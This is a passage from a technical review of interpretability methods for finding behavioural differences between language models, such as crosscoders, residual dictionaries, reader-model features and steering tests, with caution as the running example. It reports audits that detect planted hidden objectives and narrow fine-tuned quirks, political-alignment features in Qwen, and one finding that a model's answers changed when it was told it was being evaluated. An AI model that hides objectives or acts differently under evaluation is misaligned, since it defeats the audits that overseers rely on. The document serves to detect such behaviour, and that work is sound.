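Jiralerspong and Bricken build exclusivity into the dictionary. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has one set of features for P ($I_P$), one for Q ($I_Q$) and one for both ($I_S$). Each model's activation is rebuilt only from its own set and the shared one:

$$\hat{x}_P = \sum_{i \in I_P \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^P \qquad\qquad \hat{x}_Q = \sum_{i \in I_Q \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^Q$$

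A feature in P's set has no direction in Q, so training to reduce Q's reconstruction error can't make it shared. In the main experiments, each dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5 percent (about 6,553) reserved for each model. Researchers therefore choose the number of exclusive features in advance, and it would be the same even if P and Q were identical. The relative decoder norm doesn't help either, because it is always exactly 0 or 1 for these features.

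The researchers first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random transformation to the second model's concepts. The new design found more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. The new design also generally produced more false alarms, in which a reserved feature matched a shared concept or no concept.

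They argue that this is a worthwhile tradeoff for a safety audit, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm that someone can check and discard. The argument is weaker for the claim about P and Q, because a false alarm there would wrongly attribute a caution feature to P alone, which is the mistake the comparison has to avoid.

The design can also miss real differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studies models fine-tuned to have one narrow peculiarity, such as a false belief or a secret word, and reports that no existing design reliably finds the features responsible. Narrow changes add little to the reconstruction error, so training mostly fails to capture them. The paper's own version adds a term for the difference between the two models' activations, and it found relevant features in all ten models tested. But it requires subtracting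 one model's activations from the other's, so it works only for models with a common origin. If P differed from Q only in warning about drug interactions, a cross-family crosscoder might well find no feature for that difference.

### Testing exclusivity by transfer

Real models have no list of true concepts to check against, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They train a linear map directly from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and use it to translate a feature's direction. They then steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation. Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus that rating. A score of 5 means the feature's effect didn't transfer.

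For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, they took 500 features from each category and kept those with clear labels and clear steering effects. Reserved features scored 5 more often than the exclusive features of an ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored 1. If anything, the comparison favored the ordinary crosscoder, because its features were the 500 with the most extreme relative decoder norms for each model, while the reserved features were a random sample.

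A score of 5 can also mean that the translation failed. One of Llama's features made it produce text about floating islands. The translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", and the feature scored 5, although Qwen very likely has a representation of floating islands. A random sample of features that scored 5 includes hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years and the web framework Django for Qwen. The score helps rule out features that transfer easily, but a high score doesn't establish that the other model lacks the concept.

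### Political features in Qwen and Llama

The researchers began the search by labeling features automatically, which took about 500,000 queries to Claude for each pair of models. Among the features reserved for each model, 5,129 of Qwen's and 4,133 of Llama's were active and had labels that predicted their activity well. Claude then flagged 251 of Qwen's features and 351 of Llama's as potentially important. The researchers examined these further and tested promising ones by steering.

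The flagging instructions covered harmful or concerning content, such as discrimination, censorship, deception and violence, so a feature for hedging or recommending a professional would probably not have been flagged. Researchers who want to compare how cautious models are would have to write their own instructions, and should do so before they see which features belong to which model.

The most prominent Qwen feature concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the unmodified model declined to answer. Turning the feature up made it produce something close to propaganda, and turning it down made its answer more truthful. Three narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and criticism of China's foreign lending as a "debt trap". In Llama's part of the dictionary, the researchers found a feature for American exceptionalism. Turning it up changed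 a balanced answer into a strong assertion of American superiority, but turning it down had no interpretable effect.

The party-alignment feature's label mentions human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists. Someone sorting labels into values might easily have filed the feature under concern for human rights. Only the steering test showed which way it pushes the answers.

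The researchers then steered both main features on 30 prompts each. Claude rated every answer from 1 to 5 for political alignment and coherence. On the Chinese scale, smoothly declining to discuss a sensitive topic counts as 3 and obvious propaganda as 5. Turning up the party-alignment feature in Qwen raised its alignment ratings and turning it down lowered them, while the answers stayed coherent. Turning up the American feature raised the corresponding ratings in Llama. Neither feature had much effect in the other model. This last result is less informative than the others because a reserved feature has no direction of its own in the other model. Testing it there requires a translated direction, and a bad translation would also have no effect.

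To check that the features weren't about propaganda or national pride in general, the researchers also steered the models on prompts about other countries. The answers still turned to the Chinese Communist Party and the United States.

The researchers repeated the search with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS had a feature that made it identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controlled refusals related to copyright. Earlier work had led them to expect political differences but not the copyright feature, so that feature is the best example of the method revealing something new. The DeepSeek model also had a party-alignment feature, but this is only a partial replication because the model is built on Qwen3 8B.

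### Which features reappeared

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their Llama and Qwen dictionary with three different seeds, and also trained one dictionary with 3 percent of features reserved for each model and one with 1 percent. Their paper sometimes counts only the three seeds and sometimes all five runs, but the appendix lists them individually:

| Feature | Three seeds at 5% | One run at 3% | One run at 1% | All five runs |
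|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | 3 of 3 | Found | Found | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 2 of 3 | Found | Found | 4 of 5 |
| "Debt trap" lending (Qwen) | 2 of 3 | Found | Not found | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | 2 of 3 | Not found | Not found | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | 2 of 3 | Not found | Not found | 2 of 5 |

Features about Falun Gong, the origins of COVID-19 and the South China Sea each appeared in only one run. The smaller reserved sets probably had no room for some narrow features, so the last column mixes the effects of the seed and the setting.

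Even the five out of five result needs careful interpretation, because the labels change from run to run. In the first run, the party-alignment feature concerns dissent and human rights in China. In the second, it concerns authoritarian governments and communist regimes in general, and in the 1 percent run it covers the Communist Party, the Cultural Revolution and state surveillance. These may be versions of one feature or several features on a common theme. An ordinary crosscoder also found a feature for authoritarian regimes, but 1,897 other features had more extreme norms, so a researcher who read only the thousand most extreme would have missed it.

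The division between the models is more persuasive. The researchers found no features for Chinese government narratives among those only Llama has, and no features promoting American exceptionalism among those only Qwen has.

### An exclusive feature is not an exclusive concept

Most of the flagged features cover topics that appear in both reserved sets, including hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety training. Llama's set has 141 flagged features about sexual content and Qwen's has 46. The researchers report that both models refuse in similar ways when a prompt should trigger these safety features, so the difference in counts is weak evidence that Llama was trained to be much more careful about sexual content. They suspect that some of the features are false alarms, or that the models produce the same behavior through different internal mechanisms.

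The paper reports that most exclusive features do not capture a meaningful difference in behavior, and it recommends the method as a first screening, to be followed by steering and outside tests. It also limits its claim to representations. Qwen has a direction for party alignment that has no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but Llama may still be able to state the party's positions accurately. Similarly, a caution feature exclusive to P would show that P represents something about caution differently from Q, but not that P gives more warnings.

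Conversely, two models can differ in a disposition without either having a feature for it that the other lacks. When Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred flattery from Llama to Qwen, no single feature matched Llama's flattery direction well, with the closest having a cosine similarity of 0.38. They combined ten shared features, including ones for emotional first-person language and exaggerated claims. If caution is also made up of many shared features, P could be far more cautious than Q just by using them more.

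### Comparing a new model with a fixed panel

A crosscoder for two models has to be trained again for every new pair. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, instead compare each new model with a fixed panel. They train a dictionary of 65,536 features on four models together, label it and freeze it. When a new model arrives, the panel models read a collection of neutral text, which gives a list of feature scores $z(x)$ for each position. The only thing to fit is a linear map $D$ that predicts the new model's activation $h(x)$ from these scores. Whatever the map fails to predict is the residual:

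$$r(x) = h(x) - D\,z(x)$$

A second, smaller dictionary trained on the residual then supplies candidates for what the new model has and the panel doesn't.

Wu and Che used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. They trained one panel dictionary without Mistral and another without Qwen, then treated the missing model as the new one. The share of variance that each dictionary left unexplained gives an idea of what the residual contains:

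| Model | As a member of the panel | As the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 73% |

Leaving a model out of the panel raises its unexplained share by 20 to 24 percentage points. The rest of that share would be unexplained even if the model were included, so a feature in the residual may be something the panel lacks or something the dictionary reconstructs badly for every model. Researchers could tell these apart by training residual dictionaries for the panel members too.

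To test the method on known differences, Wu and Che used small additions to the weights to give the held-out models hidden objectives. One was to promote a fictional dessert brand, another to defend Ptolemy's epicycles, and the third to advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They collected answers that showed the objective and control answers that didn't, trained a residual dictionary on both, and ranked its features by how much their activity differed between the two sets. In all six runs (three seeds for each of the two model families), a feature for the planted objective ranked first. Suppressing the six top features together during generation reduced the share of test answers that showed the objective from 100 percent to zero.

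On Mistral, the researchers also tried a dictionary for the target model alone, where the best relevant feature had an average rank of 12, and a crosscoder for a pair of models, where it had an average rank of 9. The panel method is clearly better here, though someone reading the top 20 features from any of the three methods would usually have found the objective. The test was also easier than a real audit because the researchers knew which prompts would bring out the objective. Someone looking for an unknown difference between P and Q would start without such prompts.

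Wu and Che's second test used the unmodified Qwen model, so it had no planted answer. In the model's residual, they found a group of features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order before individual rights. They chose two sets of political prompts, one on which Qwen always refused to engage and one on which it always framed its answer around law and order. Suppressing the features lowered the refusal rate on the first set to 64 percent and the share of answers framed around law and order on the second to 42 percent.

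Answers to 100 control prompts on mathematics, code, recipes and the weather were essentially unchanged, which shows that the intervention left Qwen's general abilities intact. But the control prompts didn't cover other political subjects, and the intervention may also change answers on those. An automatic rubric scored the political answers, and the researchers withheld the prompts because they were sensitive, so others can't easily repeat the test.

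Mistral's residual also contained political features, including some about refusing protest permits and presenting surveillance as a defense against terrorism. The models therefore differed in framing, which a simple count of political features could have missed.

Wu and Che say that the Qwen result is relative to the panel and is not a judgment of the model's own values. The four panel models all came from Western developers. If the panel had included a close relative of Qwen, its dictionary might have contained the same features, and they would no longer have stood out. The choice of panel would matter just as much for caution. If the panel models hedged constantly, P's hedging would be among the shared features, but it might stand out as P's own if they were blunt.

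## Reading every model's answers with one dictionary

Researchers can avoid matching features between P and Q by giving both models the same prompts and passing their written answers through a third model with its own dictionary. They then compare how often each of this reader model's features fires on P's answers and on Q's. Feature 500 is the same feature with the same label for both sets of answers, and all the text goes through the same tokenizer and layer. P and Q can be closed models, such as GPT-5 or Grok-4, whose activations outsiders can't record.

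The drawback is that the features describe text. If P and Q gave the same answer word for word, the reader would produce the same features for both, even if they computed it very differently. A difference in firing is therefore a difference in output, and is not direct evidence about the features inside P or Q.

This loss matters less for a claim about a disposition, because a disposition is a tendency in behavior. The design largely ensures that the dictionaries are comparable and that the features correspond, which are two of the six premises behind the claim about P and Q. Researchers also don't need to show that a feature causes the behavior, since the answers are the behavior. But the labels can still be wrong, and the result may not hold for other prompts.

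### From answers to hypotheses

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use Llama 3.3 70B as the reader. Its dictionary has 65,536 features, which Goodfire trained on layer 50 with a million chatbot conversations. For each answer, the researchers record whether each feature fires on any token. The share of a model's answers in which feature $i$ fires is $s_i$. To find what sets one model apart from several others, they calculate

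$$D_i = s_i^{\text{target}} - \max_m s_i^m$$

where $m$ ranges over the other models. The target model thus has to exceed the highest of the others, not just their average.

They take up to 200 features with the largest differences and have Gemini 2.5 Flash write new labels for them, based on ten texts that activate each feature and ten that don't. Gemini then condenses the list into at most ten hypotheses about the answers. A language model judge checks every answer for each hypothesized property, and they report the difference in how often it finds the property. A wrong label can therefore lead to a false hypothesis, but the judge's check may rule it out.

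The researchers tested the method on known differences, such as 500 chatbot answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 different tones. GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The average was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for film descriptions from different genres. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to name the main difference itself, its answers scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for film descriptions, so the features offered no clear advantage on these easy cases.

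They then collected answers to 1,000 chat prompts from ten leading models of 2025. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than any of the other nine, and invited further interaction 46 points more often. One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton that ends with a question about how many have left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket, answered two other versions of the question and asked for more context. The full list of hypotheses also includes disclaimers such as "not a doctor", which Grok-4 used 20 points more often than the next model.

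Chance can't explain gaps of this size, because with 1,000 answers per model, the standard error of a difference is at most about 2 points. But the paper accepts any difference above 1 point as valid, which is too lenient. If a tenth of each model's answers have some property, the standard error is 1.3 points.

The lay summary of *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes Grok-4 as expressing "more caution around ambiguous queries". This goes beyond the text. Clarifying questions could come from training that discourages guessing or from training that keeps conversations going. The large gap in offers of further help fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need prompts where a wrong guess does harm.

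A system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the conversation, can produce gaps as large as those between models. When Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its answers to programming problems stated the problem's objective 23 points more often than without the message. P and Q therefore need the same system prompt. If researchers collect answers from commercial chat apps, the apps' hidden instructions could account for the whole difference between P and Q.

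### What the comparison costs

Jiang and colleagues compared their reader method with two pipelines in which a language model lists the differences between answers and then summarizes or clusters them. Finding what set each of three models apart from the others took 3.5 million tokens with the reader method, and 25 and 28 million with the two pipelines. Comparing a single pair of models took 0.7 million tokens with the reader method, and 1.7 and 1.3 million with the pipelines.

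Most of the savings come from reuse, because the reader processes each answer once and researchers can then compare any model with any other. The language-model pipelines have to start again for each comparison. Reuse therefore suits studies of a series of releases. The researchers searched answers from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, for features that became more common with each generation, and the judge confirmed that answers increasingly acknowledged trade-offs.

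These figures include only the tokens used to generate hypotheses, not those the judge uses to check them. They also don't measure money, and a token costs a different amount in Llama 3.3 70B than in Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a single comparison of P with Q, the savings may not justify the work of running a 70-billion-parameter reader. In Jiang and colleagues' two-model comparisons, the reader's hypotheses also covered the distinctive answers no better than the language-model pipelines' hypotheses did, and sometimes slightly worse.

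### Competition from a plain language model

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested the reader method against an improved language-model pipeline. In this pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, helps group similar differences, and Gemini turns each group into one hypothesis.

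Kempf and colleagues also improved the reader method. Jiang and colleagues had given the reader only the answers, but the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one. Kempf and colleagues gave the reader the prompt as well, and recorded features only on the tokens of the answer. They also raised the number of hypotheses from 10 to 40.

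The study used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and evaluated the hypotheses on a held-out set of 500 prompts. For each held-out prompt, a judge saw both answers in random order, without the models' names, and decided which one fitted the hypothesis better. The verdict $J_i$ is 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other model and 0 if it picks neither. For $n$ prompts, the frequency and accuracy of hypothesis $h$ are

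$$f(h) = \frac{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}{n} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{\#\{i : J_i = 1\}}{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}$$

Frequency measures how often the behavior occurs, and accuracy how reliably it points to the right model. A single difference score combines the two as $f\,(2\,\mathrm{acc} - 1)$ and can hide a great deal, as in this invented case with 500 prompts:

| Hypothesis | Judge picks P | Judge picks Q | Neither | Frequency | Accuracy | Difference |
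|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P hedges more | 275 | 225 | 0 | 100% | 55% | 10 points |
| P recommends a doctor more | 50 | 0 | 450 | 10% | 100% | 10 points |

Both hypotheses have a difference of 10 points, but the evidence for one is much stronger. A score of 50 to 0 is practically impossible by chance, while 275 to 225 is only 2.2 standard errors from an even split. A search through 40 hypotheses could easily find a split as uneven as 275 to 225 even if the models were identical.

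Kempf and colleagues compared three pairs of models:

| Models | Found by both methods | Only by the language-model method | Only by the reader method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B and a copy trained on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Much shorter answers, invented facts | Promotion of aggressive or rapid growth |
| Gemma 2 9B and a copy trained to assume that the user is a woman | Shorter and more repetitive answers | Invented facts | Patterns around the end of the text |
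| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables and headings in the newer one | A narrative style in the older one | More mathematical notation in the newer one, named directly |

The two methods' hypotheses had similar average scores for accuracy, frequency and interest, but differed in abstraction. Three language models rated both interest and abstraction, with abstraction running from 1 for single words or symbols to 5 for broad behavior. Across the three comparisons, the language-model method averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 for abstraction, and the reader method between 2.4 and 3.5. For Gemini, for example, the language-model method produced the hypothesis that the newer version uses tables to organize information, while the reader method produced the hypothesis that it uses more vertical bars and hyphens.

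The language-model method gets closer in one step to an abstract claim, such as one about caution. With the reader method, someone has to decide whether a higher rate of words like "consult" amounts to caution. But low-level findings are easy to check without a language model. Kempf and colleagues counted tables directly and found them in 0.7 percent of the older Gemini version's answers and 13.9 percent of the newer one's. Equations in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, rose from 5.2 to 11.1 percent.

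### Differences that the methods missed

The Qwen model trained on risky advice wrote answers of 68 tokens on average, compared with 496 for the original. Only the language-model method identified this difference, although counting words would reveal it. Features respond to what a text contains, so a dictionary may have no feature that fires when explanations are missing. The reader method did detect shorter answers in the Gemma comparison, apparently through features that respond to the end of a message. Researchers should measure simple properties such as length directly before examining features.

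Both methods missed Gemma's hidden assumption that its user is a woman. The training had worked, since the model showed the assumption on prompts like "What should I wear to a wedding?", but WildChat prompts rarely brought it out. A language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as suitable for revealing it. Even when the researchers sampled 200 answers from each model for these prompts, fewer than 7 percent seemed to assume a female user, and the trained model did not differ significantly from the original. At 7 percent, one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would produce about four examples in total.

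The judge was also inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge counted only one as assuming a female user. A judge scoring answers for caution would face many such borderline cases, because a phrase like "check the dosage" can be a warning or just part of the instructions.

If P is more careful than Q only about combining medicines, a general set of prompts could miss the difference in the same way. Researchers who already have a trait in mind should add prompts where it could appear. They should report those results separately from the general ones, because a gap on selected prompts is weak evidence of how often users would notice it.

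### Comparing predictions instead of answers

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, also use a single dictionary outside the compared models, but they apply it to text that neither model wrote. They ran Llama 2 and OLMo 2 over about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other documents, and recorded the probability each model gave every word. They combined each word's two probabilities with 768 numbers from another model, Longformer, that describe the word in its context, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features on the result. Its features group similar words in similar contexts, and the researchers kept the features whose words one model predicted clearly better than the other.

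Comparing Llama with OLMo produced more of these features than comparing model sizes or base and chat versions, even though the two models had nearly equal perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text on average. At 7 billion parameters, they scored 9.86 and 9.80. Model families can therefore differ in many consistent ways despite similar overall scores. But most of the differences concerned formatting. For instance, Llama was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and OLMo was better at predicting semicolons and spacing.

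A model can predict a word well in someone else's text without tending to write it, so Tjuatja and Neubig tested the connection. They collected 500 texts of 400 to 600 words from the 13-billion-parameter version of each model, generated without a prompt. For six of the eight strings they had chosen from the features, the expected model used the string significantly more often. Three of the six would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. Prediction and writing seem linked for some formatting habits, but the study didn't test this link for dispositions such as caution. The dictionary also has to be retrained for each pair of models, which removes the main efficiency gain of a fixed reader.

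### Longer answers contain more features

By keeping only texts of 400 to 600 words, Tjuatja and Neubig limited the effect of length. The share of answers that contain a feature has no such protection. If a feature fires on a proportion $r$ of tokens, independently from token to token, then the chance that it fires at least once in an answer of $L$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - r)^L$$

A feature that fires on 0.1 percent of tokens will appear in 18 percent of 200-token answers and 55 percent of 800-token answers. If Q writes 200-token answers and P writes 800-token answers, P will seem to hedge three times as often, even if both hedge at the same rate per token. At the average lengths of the two Qwen models, 68 and 496 tokens, the same feature would appear in about 7 and 39 percent of answers. The judge doesn't remove this effect, since a longer answer also has more places where a disclaimer can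 appear.

The obvious remedy is to divide by the number of tokens. With one reader, the tokenizer is the same for all the answers, so the rate per token doesn't have the problem that it has with separate dictionaries. But it creates a new error for features that appear once per answer, such as a closing disclaimer. In this invented example, P and Q behave alike in both respects:

| Feature | Measure | P (800 tokens) | Q (200 tokens) |
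|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words, anywhere in the text | Share of answers | 55% | 18% |
| | Firings per 1,000 tokens | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Closing disclaimer, in 40% of answers | Share of answers | 40% | 40% |
| | Firings per 1,000 tokens | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Measuring by share of answers makes P look more cautious in its hedging, while measuring by rate per token makes Q look more cautious in its disclaimers. Researchers therefore need to check where in the answers a feature fires. For features that can fire anywhere, they can use the rate per token or sample one random 200-token stretch from each answer. For features that fire in openings or closings, they can compare the first or last 100 tokens of every answer. Cutting every answer off after 200 tokens is simpler, but it would remove most closing disclaimers from P's answers and none from Q's.

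Researchers can also compare only pairs of answers to the same prompt that have similar lengths. This controls for the subject too, but if P usually writes four times as much as Q, few pairs will remain, and they will be unusual. Alternatively, researchers can ask both models to answer in about 150 words. This changes the behavior under study, but it shows what each model keeps when space is short.

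No correction for length solves the problem when length is part of the disposition. If P's answers are longer because P adds warnings, comparing answers of equal length removes some of the difference the researchers want to measure. It is best to report the result with and without the correction, along with the average lengths. If P leads only in the uncorrected figures, the researchers can claim that P's answers contain more warnings in total, but not that P warns more readily. The total may still be what matters to a user.

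### What the reader can't see

The method can reveal only differences that the reader model's dictionary has features for. Jiang and colleagues repeated some of their tests with a smaller reader model, Gemma 2 2B, and got weaker results. Its dictionary of about 16,000 features had no label containing "Croatian" or "Slavic", so the method couldn't detect a group of Croatian texts full of emojis. With a dictionary of four times as many features, the method found some of the planted patterns, but with much more noise.

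The differences between seeds that Paulo and Belrose measured also matter for a reader model. They affect P and Q alike here, but a second dictionary could suggest different hypotheses. Trying one takes little compute if the researchers have saved the reader's activations.

Goodfire removed many features related to harmful content from the Llama dictionary before releasing it, and Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of its 65,536 features. These gaps matter for a study of caution. If Q gives dangerous instructions where P refuses, the features that would describe Q's answers may be among those missing.

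A search test gives some idea of the reader's other weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues used labels to select features for a property, ranked 10,000 texts by them, and compared the ranking with one from ordinary text embeddings. The score is 1 if all the texts with the property come first. These are some of the properties with the largest gains and losses:

| Property | Texts searched | Embeddings | Reader's features |
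|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats itself | Chatbot answers | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Contains a disclaimer or warning | Mixed documents | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Asks the user questions | Chatbot answers | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Adopts a persona | Chatbot answers | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Is brief | Chatbot answers | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Uses hostile language | Mixed documents | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Is sexually explicit | Mixed documents | 0.44 | 0.06 |

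Across all the properties, the reader's features generally matched or beat the embeddings. The result for disclaimers is encouraging for comparing P and Q, although the best-matching feature was labeled as legal boilerplate in contracts, so it may miss a gentle warning in a chat. The result for questions is more worrying, because a cautious model might often ask before it acts. Some failures come from the labels rather than the dictionary. For example, the top feature for brief answers was labeled as requests for brevity, which describes the prompt rather than the answer.

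The reader also has a limited context window. The service that Jiang and colleagues used accepted at most 2,048 tokens, so they analyzed only shorter texts. Researchers would have to split long reports or records of an AI agent's work, and a feature that depends on much earlier text might then fail to fire.

Besides hiding a difference when it affects both models equally, a blind spot can create a false difference when it affects them unequally. If the reader's warning feature responds mainly to bulleted safety notes, and P uses bullets while Q gives the same advice in ordinary sentences, P will appear more cautious. Researchers can test this by having a language model rewrite P's answers in Q's format without changing the advice, then running the reader again. If P's lead disappears, it came from the formatting. The choice of reader could create a similar bias if P is a Llama model and the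 Llama reader's features fit other Llama models' writing best. Repeating the comparison with a reader from a family unrelated to either model would help check for this.

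## Testing whether a feature drives the behavior its label names

A higher firing rate for P's caution features than for Q's supports a claim about behavior only if those features help produce cautious answers. Labels can't establish that, as Qwen's party-alignment feature showed, so researchers need to change the caution features in both models and see how the answers change.

### Detecting a topic and producing it

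Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature two scores, one for detecting certain tokens and one for producing them. Both use the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step directly to a feature's direction to find the tokens that the direction favors. Let $L$ be the 20 tokens it favors most, and let $T$ be the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly in ordinary text. The input score is the share of $T$ that also appears in $L$:

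$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{\#\{t \in T : t \in L\}}{\#T}$$

For the output score, the researchers run the neutral prompt "In my experience," through the model twice, once normally and once with the feature turned up sharply. Each time, they take the token from $L$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

$$A = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $A$ with steering minus $A$ without it.

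One early-layer feature in a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. At high strength, the feature made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A later-layer feature for "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

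Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. Features in between tended to score low on both, and few features anywhere scored high on both. Steering an early caution feature in P and a late one in Q could therefore make Q look more responsive only because its feature is in a later layer.

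Output scores are useful for choosing which features to steer with. When Arad and colleagues dropped features with output scores below 0.1 on a benchmark of 500 concepts, the average steering score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the lower scores in an earlier study. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead scored about 1.07.

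The output score is limited as a test of dispositions because it measures a feature's effect on a single next token. A feature that makes a model advise against a risky plan might change the whole answer without favoring any particular word. A low output score is a reason to doubt that a caution feature makes the model more cautious, but testing this requires complete answers.

Rankings based on activity can also miss the best features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) kept the top half of a ranked list and replaced the rest with features chosen at random from around and below the cutoff. Some of these mixed sets steered better than the original list. If steering P's five most active caution features has no effect, steering lower-ranked ones still might.

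### A matched test in two models

To compare P and Q, researchers can follow these steps:

1. Choose the caution features in both models by the same rule, and decide in advance what to measure, such as the share of answers with an explicit warning.
2. Turn the features up and down over a range of strengths, using the same prompts for both models. Include some prompts, such as recipes, where a warning would be out of place.
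3. Repeat the test with random directions and with features for unrelated subjects, at matching strengths.
4. Check at every strength whether the text is still coherent.
5. Mix all the answers together, hide the model and the condition, and have judges score them.

Matching steering strengths across models takes care because their activations differ greatly in scale. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of the activations at the layers they steered and found 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. A direction added with a strength of 100 would be 6 percent as long as the average activation in Qwen, 13 percent as long in Gemma and nearly three times as long in Llama.

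One solution is to set the strength as a percentage of the activation's length, and another is to set it as a multiple of the value the feature reaches when it fires strongly in ordinary text. If strong firing amounts to 5 percent of the activation's length in P and 20 percent in Q, then matching the models on one measure leaves them four times apart on the other. Natural firing strength is the better basis for a claim about dispositions, because such a claim concerns what the feature does when it fires normally. Reporting results for both measures would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

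Random directions are needed for comparison because any large push damages the text. In Qwen, random pushes of about 63 percent of the activation's length reduced word variety to 65 percent of normal. A drop in warnings after such a push might only mean the model has stopped writing sensible answers.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used this control to study three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. When they suppressed all three together, the model sometimes wrote recipes and repair instructions with meaningless codes in place of the content. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations equally. Five other sets of three features never produced the codes in 360 answers, but they did produce broken or repetitive text in 8 to 54 percent of answers. Researchers therefore have to score the control answers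 for the specific behavior under study as well as for general quality.

Suppressing any one of the three features at the same setting left the recipes intact. The researchers conclude that the remaining features can compensate for a missing one. Suppressing all three together is also an almost twice as large a push, which explains part of the difference, but suppressing the philosophy feature alone at double strength produced the codes in only 1 of 90 answers. So if removing P's caution features one at a time changes nothing, researchers should also remove the whole group before concluding that the features don't matter.

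The usual coherence checks are too weak. They test for very short answers and for words or characters repeated many times in a row. They flagged no failures in one steered condition in Qwen, yet only 12 of 96 answers had normal word variety and no recycled phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

That condition involved the feature for AI disclaimers, such as "I don't have personal thoughts". Its label suggests that turning it up should produce more disclaimers, but they became rarer in both directions:

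| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the model replaced the disclaimers with talk of deep contemplation, though most of these answers became repetitive. The result was cleaner when the researchers moderately turned down a similar feature in Gemma. Disclaimers fell from 97 to 61 percent of answers, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6 to 100 percent, with almost no loss of word variety. Someone who tested a caution feature at only one strength could mistake the direction of its effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no further coherent switch of this kind. It remains unclear how common such switches are, because the output was already incoherent across much of the tested range.

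### Do shared features have the same effects?

SharedSAE, the dictionary trained on four model families at once, allows a direct test of whether a feature with the same meaning across models also has the same effect. Ognev and colleagues calculated input and output scores for its labeled features in each model. Across the six pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. Squaring these gives about 0.27 and 0.23, so a feature's score in one model explains roughly a quarter of the variation in its score in another. The researchers describe the alignment of function as partial.

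They also added each of 280 features to the activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. For the same feature in two models, the typical overlap between the lists was 19 percent, compared with zero for mismatched features. The true agreement is probably higher, because the comparison counts only identical strings. For example, a geology feature promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

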